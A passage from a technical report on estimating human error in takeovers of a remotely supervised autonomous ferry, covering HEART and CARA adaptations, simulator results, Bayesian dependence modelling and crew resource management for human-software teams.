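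If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the ferry's HEP is between 0.007 and 0.69. Even the lower figure exceeds the limit of 0.0025, so the company can reject the original design, provided type F is not far too pessimistic. With the earlier warning, the lower figure falls to 0.0028, just above the limit, so the company needs simulator trials to judge the improved design. De Abreu and colleagues also recommend such trials because remote ships have no long record of real operation to learn from.

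## Adapting HEART to supervision and takeover

HEART's generic task types mostly describe people who operate equipment themselves. None of them fits an operator who must notice that software has failed to detect a boat. Three industries have rewritten HEART to suit their work, and an analyst can adapt it to the ferry in much the same way.

### The nuclear, air traffic and rail versions

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes NARA (Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment, 2004) as an advanced version of HEART for the nuclear field. Its developers kept HEART's formula, but wrote new task types for nuclear operators and based the probabilities on recorded errors. According to Acmena's *Quantifying Human Reliability in Safety Analysis* (2023), Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board later produced RARA (Railway Action Reliability Assessment), also based on HEART.

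The air traffic version, CARA (Controller Action Reliability Assessment), is the most useful model for the ferry because controllers also watch moving traffic on a screen. *CARA* (Kirwan and Gibson, 2007) sets out its technical basis. *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases* (Gibson and Kirwan) then tests it on three safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough.

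They took the task types from analyses of what controllers do. To estimate the base probabilities, they searched an error database and the research literature, and collected some new data in simulations. Where several studies covered a task, they used the geometric mean, which keeps one high figure from dominating. For example, the geometric mean of 0.001 and 0.1 is 0.01, whereas the ordinary average is about 0.05. They also calculated a 95% interval for each mean. Where they had too little data, they entered a provisional number and labelled it a "holding value".

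CARA's multipliers have a weaker basis than its base probabilities, so an analyst who borrows from CARA should trust the multipliers less. Gibson and Kirwan derived the multipliers from those in older methods, including HEART, and warn that some have little support.

The three safety cases required 27 assessments. In the safety case for an aircraft landing system, an earlier HEART analysis had used only two task types. CARA used six, and because these fitted the work better, the analysts needed fewer error-producing conditions. Most results were within a factor of ten of HEART's. As Gibson and Kirwan acknowledge, this agreement doesn't show that either method is accurate.

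### Task types for the ferry

An adaptation for the ferry could follow these steps:

1. Take the operator's tasks from the H-SIA map, keeping requested and unrequested takeovers apart.
2. Write a task type for each, stating what information the operator has.
3. List the conditions that vary from one takeover to another.
4. Remove any condition that a task type already includes.
5. Find data for the base probabilities, then for the multipliers, and label every provisional value.
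6. Recalibrate the values with trials at the ferry's own control desk.
7. Test the result on trials that played no part in the recalibration.

CARA can supply provisional base probabilities for the fifth step. The matches in this table are suggestions.

| Ferry task | Closest task type in CARA | Base probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the radar for other boats at a scheduled check | Active search of a display with some confusable information | 0.005 | 0.002–0.02 |
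| Notice that a boat's label has changed colour | Respond to a visual change in the display | 0.13 | 0.05–0.3 |
| Respond to a takeover request | Respond to a unique and trusted sound and visual signal | 0.0004 | not given |
| Notice a silent failure | Identify an unanticipated change on the radar display | 0.3 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Find a way between two boats in a hurry | Solve a complex conflict under time pressure | 0.19 | 0.09–0.39 |
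| Press the right one of two buttons | Physical slip with two simple choices | 0.002 | 0.0008–0.004 |

The error probability for noticing a silent failure is 750 times that for responding to an alarm. A single "takeover" task type would hide this difference. The alarm value applies only when operators trust the alarm, so it would not suit a ferry whose alarms are mostly false.

An unrequested takeover requires the operator to notice the failure and then find a way between the boats. If errors in these two steps are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.7 × 0.81), or about 43%. This is only a starting value, because air traffic controllers direct the traffic themselves, and an operator who only watches might do worse.

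### Conditions, and how to avoid counting them twice

The existing lists cover some of the ferry operator's difficulties but not others.

| Proposed condition | Closest existing maximum multiplier | Possible double counting |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque machine state: the operator cannot see which boats the software has registered | HEART: 8 for operator and designer picturing the system differently, 4 for poor feedback. CARA: 5 for poor feedback | Two of these conditions for the same screen |
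| Over-reliance on the software | CARA lists "trust in system" without a number | A base probability measured among people who already relied on the software |
| Sudden change from watching to acting | CARA: 10 for a shift from anticipating to reacting | Shortage of time |
| Long, quiet watch | HEART: 1.1 for inactivity. CARA: 3 for low vigilance | Over-reliance, if both explain why the operator was not looking |
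| Several ferries to supervise | HEART and CARA: 6 for too much information. CARA: 10 for traffic complexity | A task type that is already complex |

The choice of list can greatly change the result. Replacing HEART's multiplier of 1.1 for inactivity with CARA's 3 for low vigilance would raise the earlier estimate for a requested takeover from 0.069 to 0.19, though neither multiplier is based on people supervising ferries.

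Neither list gives a number for over-reliance, and an analyst should not invent one. Until simulator trials provide a figure, it is better to record over-reliance as an unquantified reason why the estimate may be too low.

Gibson and Kirwan tell analysts not to add the time pressure condition to the task type for a complex conflict under time pressure, because that would count time pressure twice. Adding it with the ferry's time factor of 5 would raise the probability from 0.19 to 0.95. Similarly, analysts should not add a condition for the missing alarm to the task type for a silent failure, which already assumes that no alarm sounds.

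### The milliAmpere2 experiment

The closest match to the ferry example is a simulator experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which used a virtual copy of milliAmpere2. The 32 participants, aged 18 to 65, were 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly played computer or console games. Eleven of the navigators held the highest class of certificate. All participants faced the two-boat scenario described earlier.

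The experiment varied five performance shaping factors, each with two levels:

| Factor | Easier level | Harder level |
|---|---|---|
| Available time, from the start of the hazard to the collision | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Task complexity | One ferry, fewer than ten boats | Three ferries, fifteen boats |
| Pre-warning | Takeover request on the screen | No request |
| Boredom | 5 minutes of watching before the hazard | 30 minutes |
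| Experience | Navigator or gamer, with no level assumed to be easier | |

The simulator recorded positions, speeds and control inputs five times a second. A takeover was timely if the participant took control before the ferry and the second boat collided. It was of adequate quality if, at that moment, both boats were farther away than the combined length of two vessels, about 15 metres. The same distance was used to judge the manoeuvre that followed. In interviews, participants said whether they had noticed the danger in advance and whether they had followed a strategy.

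Cheng and colleagues told participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear the takeover request. The experiment therefore couldn't measure how often an operator looks away or misses an alert.

Cheng and colleagues analysed the results with a Bayesian network, in which each box stands for something that can vary, such as available time or takeover quality, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each box has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its causes' values. The researchers drew an arrow from a factor to a measure only where an analysis of variance found a statistically significant effect (p below 0.05), and filled the tables with the proportions observed in the trials.

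These are the proportions of takeovers that came too late:

| Situation | With a takeover request | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, one ferry | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20 seconds, three ferries | 0.25 | 1 |
| 60 seconds, one or three ferries | 0 | 0 |

Available time had by far the clearest effect on takeover time (p < 0.0001), and nobody with 60 seconds took over too late. A takeover is adequate if it is timely and far enough from the two boats. If the other factors are equally likely to be at either level, the network gives an adequate takeover in 69% of cases with 60 seconds but only 20% with 20 seconds.

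Cheng and colleagues rank task complexity next, followed by pre-warning, but their table shows little difference between the two. Averaged over the other conditions, supervising three ferries instead of one raises the share of late takeovers from about 6% to 31%, and removing the request has the same effect.

Taking over in time did not guarantee a good manoeuvre. In the network, 12% of manoeuvres are adequate, 75% are inadequate and 13% are failures when every factor is equally likely to be at either level. The standard for an adequate manoeuvre was strict, because it required both a strategy and a safe distance from both boats throughout. A failure was a collision after the takeover, which happened in three sessions. In ten other sessions, the boats collided before anyone took over.

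### Boredom and experience in the experiment

Cheng and colleagues write in their summary that boredom mattered only in combination with available time. However, in their detailed results, boredom affected takeover quality, strategy and the distances kept during the manoeuvre, though it had no significant effect on takeover time (p = 0.16).

The effect was not always harmful, either. With 20 seconds available, half of the participants who had watched for 30 minutes stayed clear of both boats after taking over, compared with none of those who had watched for five minutes. These figures exclude sessions in which the boats collided before a takeover, so they describe only the people who reacted in time, and there were few of them. The experiment is weak evidence about boredom in either direction, and watching for half an hour under instruction is quite unlike working an eight-hour shift with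 a phone on the desk.

Navigators and gamers did not differ significantly on any measure (p = 0.99 for takeover time). However, the two groups do not represent expert and novice ferry operators, because the navigators knew traffic at sea and the gamers knew screens and joysticks. These advantages may have cancelled out. Gideon and Boring (2024), in *Experience-Performance Impact Curve (EPIC)*, also argue that experience changes how strongly time pressure affects decisions, which a comparison of group averages could miss. The experiment therefore does not show that ferry companies can skip training.

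### Comparing the results with HEART's multipliers

| Factor | Share of takeovers too late, easier and harder level | Ratio | Closest maximum multiplier in HEART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0% and 38% | Cannot be calculated | 11, too little time |
| Task complexity | 6% and 31% | 5 | 6, too much information |
| No takeover request | 6% and 31% | 5 | 4, poor feedback |
| Boredom | No significant difference | | 1.1, prolonged inactivity |
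| Experience | No significant difference | | 3, inexperience |

The middle rows look similar, but a ratio of 5 is an average of very different situations. With 60 seconds available, neither complexity nor the missing request caused any late takeovers. With 20 seconds, each alone raised the share of late takeovers from 0 to 25%, and together they raised it to 100%. Adding their effects would give only 50%, and multiplying doesn't work because the starting share is zero.

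This pattern may be partly chance. The proportions for 20 seconds are all multiples of a quarter, so some may come from as few as four trials. If the true rate were 50%, four late takeovers out of four would still happen about 6% of the time. If a result of zero came from only four trials, the true rate could be as high as 60%.

Time behaves more like a threshold than a multiplier. For the ferry, it may be better to estimate the probability that an operator needs more time than is available. The NRC has funded a structured consultation of experts on ways to estimate this probability. Suppose the time operators need is lognormally distributed, with a median of 15 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the natural log scale. About 24% of operators would then need more than 20 seconds, but only 0.03% would need more than 60. HEART's maximum multiplier of 11 for time shortage is too small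 to represent that difference.

The 0.03% is almost certainly too low for a real control room because it leaves out the chance that the operator is absent or distracted. The analyst should estimate that probability separately and add it.

Cheng and colleagues name several limits of their simulator, including its simplified traffic and the use of only two levels for each factor. People may also behave differently in a virtual harbour, where nobody is at risk. Even with more realistic graphics, participants in an experiment would expect something to happen. An operator may have come to trust the software after watching it work reliably for months, and an hour-long trial cannot create that kind of trust.

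### Turning trial results into a multiplier

Suppose the ferry company runs its own trials, and operators fail in 12 of 40 takeovers at short notice and in 3 of 40 at long notice (these figures are invented). The failure rates are 0.30 and 0.075, so short notice multiplies the rate by 4.

With so few failures, the ratio is uncertain. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of what the analyst believed before the trials, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, the average of the updated estimate is:

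(failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

That gives 13/42, or 0.310, for short notice and 4/42, or 0.095, for long notice. Their ratio is 3.25, which is lower than 4 because the prior moves both rates towards one half and raises the smaller one proportionally more.

The 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.3 to 12. Short notice probably raises the failure rate, but the trials can't show whether it does so by a third or tenfold. With ten times as many trials and the same failure rates, the interval would narrow to between about 2.8 and 5.8. A company that can't run 800 trials should use the whole interval in its calculation, not just the 3.25.

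The ratio also needs some conversion before it can go into HEART:

- **Maximum effect.** HEART's multipliers describe the worst case. If the trials represent only half of the worst possible shortage of time, the analyst has to solve (M − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 4, which gives a maximum multiplier M of 7.
- **High failure rates.** A rate of 0.3 can rise by a factor of 3.3 at most, because no probability exceeds 1. Ratios from difficult trials may therefore be too low for easier tasks. Comparing odds reduces the problem. The odds of failure are 12/28 at short notice and 3/37 at long notice, a ratio of about 5.3.
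- **Other conditions.** If the short-notice trials also took place at the end of the shift, the ratio combines the effects of time and fatigue. The company should assign the two kinds of trial at random.

The long-notice trials also give a base probability for the company's own desk, 0.075 or 0.095 depending on the calculation. This figure may be more useful than the multiplier, because the choice of task type affects HEART's result more than anything else does.

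### When the software and the operator fail together

The risk of a silent failure depends on the software and the operator both missing the same boat. Suppose the software misses a dangerous boat with probability 0.001, and an operator watching the same traffic misses one with probability 0.07. If the two are independent, the probability that both miss the boat is:

0.001 × 0.07 = 0.00007

But the two are unlikely to be independent, as the example of the dark kayaks showed. If the operator misses half of the boats that the software misses, the probability becomes:

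0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

This is seven times as high, although the overall error rates of the software and the operator have not changed. (These figures are invented too.) HEART has no rule for this kind of dependence.

THERP provides a quick approximation, with fixed levels of dependence between one failure and the next. For high dependence, the probability of the second error is (1 + HEP) ÷ 2, which gives 0.535 for the ferry operator. This is close to the invented one half, but analysts still need a separate reason to choose "high" over "moderate", which would give 0.20. Analysts sometimes set a minimum for the combined probability instead. There is no agreed minimum, and applying one everywhere can distort the ranking of risks.

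A Bayesian network makes the reason for the dependence explicit. On the ferry, one box might stand for visibility, with arrows to the software's error and the operator's error:

| Visibility | Share of encounters | Software misses the boat | Operator misses the boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.0167 |
| Poor | 10% | 0.0091 | 0.55 |
| All encounters | 100% | 0.001 | 0.07 |

Within each row the two errors are independent. The probability that an encounter has good visibility and both errors occur is 0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.0167, or about 0.0000015. For poor visibility it is 0.1 × 0.0091 × 0.55, or about 0.0005. Almost all of the danger therefore comes from the tenth of encounters that have poor visibility.

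The network also works backwards from an observation. If the software misses a boat, the probability of poor visibility rises from 10% to 91%, and the probability that the operator misses it too rises from 7% to about 50%. A thermal camera might improve the second row of the diagram, whereas general training in watching the screen would mostly improve the first.

Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, distinguish three kinds of dependence. On the ferry they would look like this:

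- **Sequential dependence.** The operator needs to take over only if the software fails, so one event decides whether the other arises. An event diagram can represent this.
- **Static causal dependence.** The same condition affects both errors, as poor visibility does.
- **Dynamic causal dependence.** The first error changes the conditions for what follows. An operator who misses the takeover request has less time and more stress when choosing a manoeuvre.

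Their worked example covers only the static kind. In a nuclear plant without power, a crew has to follow a procedure and then open valves by hand. Stress and poor teamwork can disrupt both tasks. Good communication during the procedure is evidence that neither is a serious problem, so the probability of operating the wrong valve falls from 0.000457 to 0.000447.

That reduction of 2% is small, and the calculation overstates it. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh updated the probabilities by dividing by 1 instead of by the probability of good communication, about 0.987. With the correct divisor, the probability of poor teamwork falls from 0.438 to 0.436, not to 0.430. Dependence can still make the next error less likely after a success. For example, a ferry operator who answers a request at once has shown that they are at the desk and awake.

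A network's results are only as accurate as the numbers in its tables. The ferry company can estimate the share of encounters in poor visibility from weather records, but it has to measure the operator's figure of 0.55 by replaying difficult encounters in a simulator.

### Other sources of data

Few companies can run enough trials to fill every table. Scarce data and reliance on expert judgement still limit the whole field, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

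Expert judgement is the easiest substitute to obtain. In *A hybrid human reliability analysis approach*, Sezer, Ahn and colleagues (2024) combined expert opinions with CREAM and a Bayesian network, and estimated the reliability of a remotely controlled ship's operator at 0.888, which is an error probability of 0.112. Using this figure in the ferry calculation would be a mistake, because it describes remote operation in general and not a single takeover. The third decimal place also suggests more precision than expert opinions can provide.

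Research on driverless cars is more useful for finding conditions than for estimating their effects. Building on their 2024 work, Correa-Jullian and colleagues adapted performance shaping factors to teams of remote operators and automated cars. Their factors for the operator include the number of vehicles, connection delays and trust in the system. They describe the software with similar factors, including "system maturity", which covers the situations in its data, its test results and the conditions it is certified for. An analyst could use these factors to check whether the ferry's list of conditions is complete, but couldn't get multipliers from them because they come without error rates.

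Nuclear power has much better data. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, arranges the data behind IDHEAS in 27 tables. The data come from nuclear plants, other industries and experiments. One table covers how transparent a system is to its users, so it is an obvious place to look for a figure for an opaque machine state. Others cover combined conditions and the time people need.

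*Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* (Levine, 2025) builds three Bayesian networks from nuclear training simulator data, research literature and expert knowledge. It compares the results with operating experience from German plants and with an American study of crews in a simulator. The ferry company cannot use these probabilities directly, but it could check its own in the same way.

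Language models are a newer and more doubtful source. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used three language-model agents to play the crew of a nuclear control room. Each agent had a role, a rank and typical behaviour under stress, and all three read a shared conversation. A program fed them events from the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 or Chernobyl in 1986. Another agent then measured, among other things, how long the crew took to make a decision and how often its members kept their concerns to themselves.

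The simulated crew at Three Mile Island took 134.8 minutes to reach the decision, compared with 138 in reality, but the simulation steered the crew towards that result. A hidden moderator corrected agents whose behaviour was historically implausible, including those who recovered too early, and the role descriptions drew on what the real crews had done. Even so, only 43.5% of the Three Mile Island results and 52.6% of the Chernobyl results passed a test of face validity, which checks whether results look plausible.

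Both accidents are also famous, so the models' training data probably included accounts of them. A fairer test would use unpublished simulator sessions and no moderator, and would compare the predicted error rates with the real ones. Until someone does this, simulated crews may help an analyst think of ways a team could go wrong, but the analyst should not use them to estimate an HEP.

| Source | What it offers the ferry analyst | What its developers checked it against |
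|---|---|---|
| CARA | Task types and provisional base probabilities | HEART's results in one safety case |
| milliAmpere2 experiment | Effects of time, complexity and warnings | No real operation yet |
| Sezer and colleagues | An overall expert estimate | No observed error rates reported |
| Correa-Jullian and colleagues | A list of possible conditions | Nothing, as the work is conceptual |
| Levine | A way to build and check a network | Plant experience and simulator crews |
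| TEAM-SimHRA | Ideas for team failures | Two well-known accidents |

### When a software update makes the estimate obsolete

An HEP for supervision describes an operator working with a particular version of the software. As Correa-Jullian and colleagues point out, an update can change the division of tasks as well as the procedures and information that people rely on. The ferry company should recalculate if an update changes any of the following:

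- which situations the software handles itself
- when it requests a takeover, or how often it does so without need
- what the operator sees, or what a control does
- which boats the software misses

The last change is the easiest to overlook because it can look like a pure improvement. An update that reduces the software's misses has probably removed the easier cases, so the operator may miss a larger share of the boats that remain. Suppose the software's misses fall from 0.001 to 0.0004, but the operator's miss rate for those boats rises from 50% to 80%. The combined probability falls from 0.0005 to 0.00032. If the company assumed that the operator still missed half, it would calculate 0.0002 and overestimate the benefit of the update.

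The company can find such changes by keeping a library of recorded encounters and replaying them with each new version. If the requests come at the same moments and the software misses the same boats, the company can probably keep the old estimate. Otherwise, the operators need new trials, starting with the encounters that have changed.

Some changes develop slowly after an update. If better software reduces the number of takeovers from 40 a year to 10, operators get less practice and have more reason to trust the machine, so the HEP may rise even though the screens look the same. The company should also compare its estimate with what happens in service. If the HEP were 0.028, for example, five or more failures in 40 takeovers would occur less than 1% of the time. After such a result, the company should stop using the estimate and find out what has changed.

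## Adapting crew resource management to teams that include machines

A ferry company whose operators fail too many takeovers can change the software, the screens or the training. Ordinary training covers technical skills such as reading the radar and berthing the ferry, whereas crew resource management (CRM) teaches people to communicate, lead, share work, monitor each other and make decisions together. Airlines must by law give this training to their pilots and cabin crew. CRM's developers designed it for teams of people, so a company adapting it for an operator and a machine has to decide what the operator can learn and what designers must build into the software.

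### From captains' attitudes to threats and errors

By the 1970s, aircraft had become so reliable that most new airline accidents involved the crew. In 1979, NASA held a workshop on the problem after several accidents that investigators blamed partly on authoritarian captains. Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Whither CRM?*, describe six generations of crew resource management training since then, though they think the training changed more gradually than a division into generations suggests.

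The earliest courses borrowed from management training and tried to change individual pilots, assessing each one's personality and leadership style. Pilots disliked them. Changes of attitude in the classroom were also hard to measure and did not reliably carry over to the cockpit. From the mid-1980s, trainers concentrated on the crew as a team, and "cockpit resource management" became "crew resource management". In the 1990s, they extended the courses to cover automation and the work of cabin crew and maintenance staff, and moved much of the practice into flight simulators.

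By the late 1990s, courses had accepted that every crew makes errors, and taught crews to avoid errors, trap them or mitigate their effects. Since the early 2000s, threat and error management has extended this approach to threats, which are conditions that make trouble more likely, such as bad weather or an inexperienced colleague. On the ferry it might work like this:

- **Avoid.** The forecast says fog at four o'clock, so the operator arranges for a colleague to take one of the three ferries before then.
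- **Trap.** In the fog, the operator selects the wrong ferry. The colleague hears its name and speaks up before the operator sends a command.
- **Mitigate.** Nobody notices in time, and the wrong ferry moves off towards the pier. The operator stops it and then deals with the right one.

Critics object that this approach assumes crews can identify most threats in advance. With a silent failure, for example, the operator can prepare for the software to miss a boat, but cannot know in advance which boat it will miss or when.

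### Does CRM prevent accidents?

Pollitt and colleagues cite two large reviews of CRM, from 2006 and 2008, which also covered fields outside aviation. Trainees generally valued the training and reported better attitudes and behaviour, but neither review could establish whether it made organisations safer.

Failures are rare, which is part of the difficulty. With an error probability of 0.028 and 40 takeovers a year, the ferry company would expect 5.6 failed takeovers in five years. If a course halved the error rate, the company would expect 2.8, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Airline accidents are much rarer. The missing evidence therefore doesn't show that CRM fails, but without evidence of a benefit, an analyst has no basis for lowering an HEP just because the operators have attended a course.

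The quality of the training also varies. Pollitt and colleagues, who include airline captains and CRM trainers, describe courses that airlines have reduced to lectures or e-learning, although CRM began as something people practised together. Pilots often write the courses without help from training specialists, and regulators prescribe long lists of topics but say little about their content. Pollitt and colleagues chose their literature without a fixed search procedure, so their review is more useful for identifying these weaknesses than for judging how common they are.

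### Six skills with a machine on the team

Pollitt and colleagues also report a 2025 proposal by Takacs and others for an "AI-CRM" that would treat AI as a full teammate. Takacs and others expect AI to handle most monitoring and routine work in future cockpits, while pilots remain critical in abnormal situations. Such a framework would have to cover trust, communication, leadership, workload and dependence on automation, and preserve the pilot's authority. No one has yet tested it as a course.

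*Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a NASA paper by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes how each skill that CRM teaches could work in a team of people and automation. Most of these counterparts depend on two design features. One is two-way communication, so that the operator can give the machine information as well as receive it. The other is a working agreement, which sets out in advance who does what in each situation. The ferry's working agreement might let the software avoid one boat by itself but require it to request a takeover when there are two.

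**Briefing.** A crew briefs before a flight to agree on the plan and identify likely threats. The ferry operator has to learn to enter what the software cannot detect, such as a sailing school that will launch twelve dinghies at three o'clock, and the software needs a way to accept it. Shively and colleagues suggest a "briefing interface", because a route is easy to transfer digitally but a list of concerns is not. Human crews also use a briefing to judge each other's condition. An operator can see that a colleague is tired, but will not know that the radar performed badly last night unless the screen lists recent faults.

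**Cross-checking.** Airline crews use a "verbalize, verify, monitor" routine. A pilot states an intended action, a colleague checks it against the plan, and both watch the result. The operator can learn to state a manoeuvre before making it, but this helps only if the software can receive the statement and compare it with the traffic. The software should also display its next manoeuvre before starting it. Unlike a human colleague, who may notice something nobody asked about, the software can only check for boats it has registered. Its confirmation should therefore read "clear of two tracked boats" instead of just "clear", so that an operator who can see three boats knows the software has missed one.

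CRM teaches junior crew members to challenge a captain, and captains to listen. People still find this difficult. Pollitt and colleagues cite a study in which many first officers hesitated to speak when the atmosphere in the cockpit discouraged it. Social pressure does not stop software from issuing a warning, so the training has to concentrate on the operator, who must take warnings seriously and also challenge bad advice. *Training Challenges in Human* (Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry, 2026) recommends teaching pilots to say aloud when they are uncertain or when a system's output differs from what they expected.

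Designers have to decide when and how the software should interrupt. Shively and colleagues suggest a working agreement that lets the software make a new proposal only if the proposal would reduce risk or cost by more than a set amount. They also want the software to have several ways to get a person's attention, since it can't tap an inattentive operator on the shoulder as a human colleague could. They don't say how to make the operator listen, and a training course can't solve that problem if most of the alarms are false.

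**Sharing the workload.** When an engine fails, a captain may ask the first officer to fly and handle the radio. A ferry operator has to learn to shed work before the second emergency arrives. The operator could press a single button to have the software keep the other two ferries at the quay after they dock. Shively and colleagues also consider software that detects overload and takes over tasks by itself, but they point out that announcing the change could distract someone who is already too busy. With a button, the operator chooses the moment and knows who is doing what. The software can only take on tasks its designers prepared it for, while a human colleague can improvise help with almost anything.

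**Leadership.** Shively and colleagues expect a person to remain in command, except perhaps if the pilot is incapacitated. The operator therefore has to learn the software's strengths and limits and decide when to stop following it. The crew of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, had to make that decision in 2010 after an engine failure damaged many of the aircraft's systems. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe how the crew worked through a large number of computer alerts, some of which told them to repeat actions they had already taken. The pilots eventually set the alerts aside and planned the landing around the systems that still worked.

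The software must accept commands at any time and show what still works so that the operator can make decisions. Some leadership duties do not apply to machines. Shively and colleagues carry over a list of a leader's duties that includes motivating the team and creating a positive atmosphere, but an operator need not do either for a collision-avoidance program.

**Debriefing.** Human colleagues can explain what they were thinking and act differently the next day. The ferry's software can provide a log of what it detected and which rule it applied, but it will behave the same way tomorrow unless someone changes it. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* recommends that teams use debriefings to update both the AI and the human procedures. The operator should therefore learn to report what surprised them, and the company needs an engineer to receive and answer these reports.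 Ziakkas and colleagues also recommend that crews discuss confusion they handled well, which is useful on a ferry that has few accidents to learn from.

### A takeover briefing and challenge routine for the ferry

The following routine is an illustration, and the ferry company would have to test it in a simulator. It begins with a briefing of a few minutes at the start of each shift:

1. The operator names the day's main threats aloud and enters those that affect the route. The screen shows what the software has changed in response.
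2. The screen lists the software's limits, recent faults and any update since the operator's last shift. The operator reads these aloud.
3. With the ferry at the quay, the operator takes control, checks that the joystick works and hands control back.
4. The operator reviews the fallback manoeuvre for each part of the route, which the software will carry out if nobody answers a takeover request.
5. A colleague at the next desk confirms that they can help, or the operator records that nobody can.

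Suppose the ferry has stopped for a motorboat and a second boat is approaching. The takeover then runs as follows:

1. A recorded voice gives the ferry's name, the danger and what the software is doing about it: "Ferry Two. Second boat to port, 160 metres. Stopped for motorboat. Not avoiding second boat."
2. The operator says "taking Ferry Two", so that the colleague hears it, and presses the takeover button. The software keeps control until the screen confirms manual mode.
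3. The operator counts the boats on the camera picture and compares the number with the outlines that the software has drawn.
4. The operator presses a button for the intended direction. The software checks that direction and responds with "clear of two tracked boats" or with the name and position of an obstacle.
5. If there is an obstacle, the operator chooses another direction or presses "seen" to override the warning. The software repeats an overridden warning once, in a different form, if the distance keeps shrinking.
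6. Afterwards, the operator hands control back only when every boat has an outline and the screen shows a sensible next manoeuvre.

In this version the software can't block the thrusters in the fifth step, though simulator trials might justify a different choice. Selecting a direction takes about a second, much less than drawing a route, but gives the software less to check.

The operator may not answer the request at all. The second boat is 160 metres away and closing at 4 metres per second, so it will arrive in 40 seconds. The ferry needs 12 seconds to get clear, and the schedule below starts the fallback with 16 seconds left, which allows a four-second margin.

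| Time to collision | What happens if nobody has taken control |
|---|---|
| 40 seconds | The software requests a takeover |
| 34 seconds | It repeats the request with a different sound and alerts the colleague |
| 24 seconds | It announces the fallback manoeuvre, and the colleague may take control without asking |
| 16 seconds | It sounds the horn and begins the fallback |

This gives the operator 24 seconds to respond. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed longer, so the ferry needs a fallback. It might reverse along the water it has just crossed, if the sensors show nothing there. This manoeuvre will sometimes be wrong, because the software requested help when it could not reliably avoid two boats. If trials show that reversing is no better than staying put, the company needs a second person on watch whenever the ferry sails.

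Silence from the software is harder to interpret, because it can mean that all is well, that the software has missed a boat or that the connection has failed. A clock on the screen that advances only when new data arrive would reveal a failed connection. The operator checks for missed boats by counting boats and outlines every time the ferry stops, even without an alert. If an approaching boat has no outline, the operator takes control immediately, without first asking the software for an explanation.

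If the screen does not confirm manual mode within two seconds, the operator tries the backup connection once. If that fails too, the operator warns nearby boats and harbour control by radio, while the colleague sends help. The operator must know from the briefing what the ferry does by itself when it loses the connection, because they can no longer change its behaviour.

### What training experiments have measured

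*Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) investigated whether people can efficiently learn teamwork skills for working with AI agents. Other experiments suggest that this depends on the kind of training and what the researchers count as success.

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment most relevant to error. Thirty teams, each with a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. The participants believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher following a script. The script included pilot failures, such as misunderstanding a message or making a poor decision, and the drone's equipment also failed at times.

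Before these missions, each team received coordination training, calibration training or, in the control group, neither. In coordination training, the pilot sent and requested information earlier than usual so that the others would pick up the habit. Calibration training lowered participants' expectations of the pilot and encouraged them to keep trying when it failed.

Teams with coordination training photographed targets faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures. They also sent more information per request, a sign that members anticipated what the others needed. Teams with calibration training kept a steadier trust in the pilot but did not perform better than the control group. At a ferry company, a lesson on the software's limits may therefore make operators' trust more realistic without improving takeovers.

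Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures, but the advantage they report is with the pilot's failures. The study averaged only ten teams per group, so the result needs repeating. It also concerns recovery from a machine's errors, not people's own errors. The method is still attractive for the ferry because the machine delivered the training. In a training session, the ferry's software could announce its plans unusually early and request the operator's plans just as early.

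*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting to know a machine before working with it. Each of the 60 participants flew a simulated aircraft while a program flew another, and the pair identified targets, some of which were armed. One group read a six-page description of the program, another practised with it for one round, and a control group did neither. All three groups then played four rounds of four minutes.

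Participants who read about the program adopted sophisticated strategies fastest and understood its design better, but they also avoided risks, which kept them from scoring highly. Those who had practised with the program took more risks and tried more ways of controlling it, though they felt less sure how it worked internally. In interviews, participants valued knowing how the program made decisions and where it was stronger than they were, but most found its exact formulas too complicated to use. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a written description with structured practice and free exploration.

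The researchers measured situation awareness, workload and trust as well as the game score. The game deducted 400 points when players lost their own aircraft, as many as they earned for identifying 40 targets, so a low score could come from either a serious mistake or too much caution. Caution is often correct on a passenger ferry, so a high score in this game is a poor guide to who would operate one safely.

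Two related papers compare guided with self-directed practice. In *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024) ran two small pilots with a virtual-reality game in which players build railway lines and can ask a software agent for help. The first pilot had eight volunteers. Those with guided practice had to give the agent set tasks, and later had to use it for an action every 30 seconds. The others practised as they liked.

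In the test sessions, all four guided players used the agent, about once for every twelve actions of their own. Only one self-directed player used it. Five new volunteers, who all had guided practice, also used it. But guided practice did not increase the number of passengers delivered. Wu and colleagues suggest that free practice may have taught players more about designing the railway itself.

In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison with a logistics task. Guided practice again led to much more robust teamwork, and this time the guided teams also tended to score higher. Using the agent helped most when the stakes were highest, although this finding came only from a later analysis of the data.

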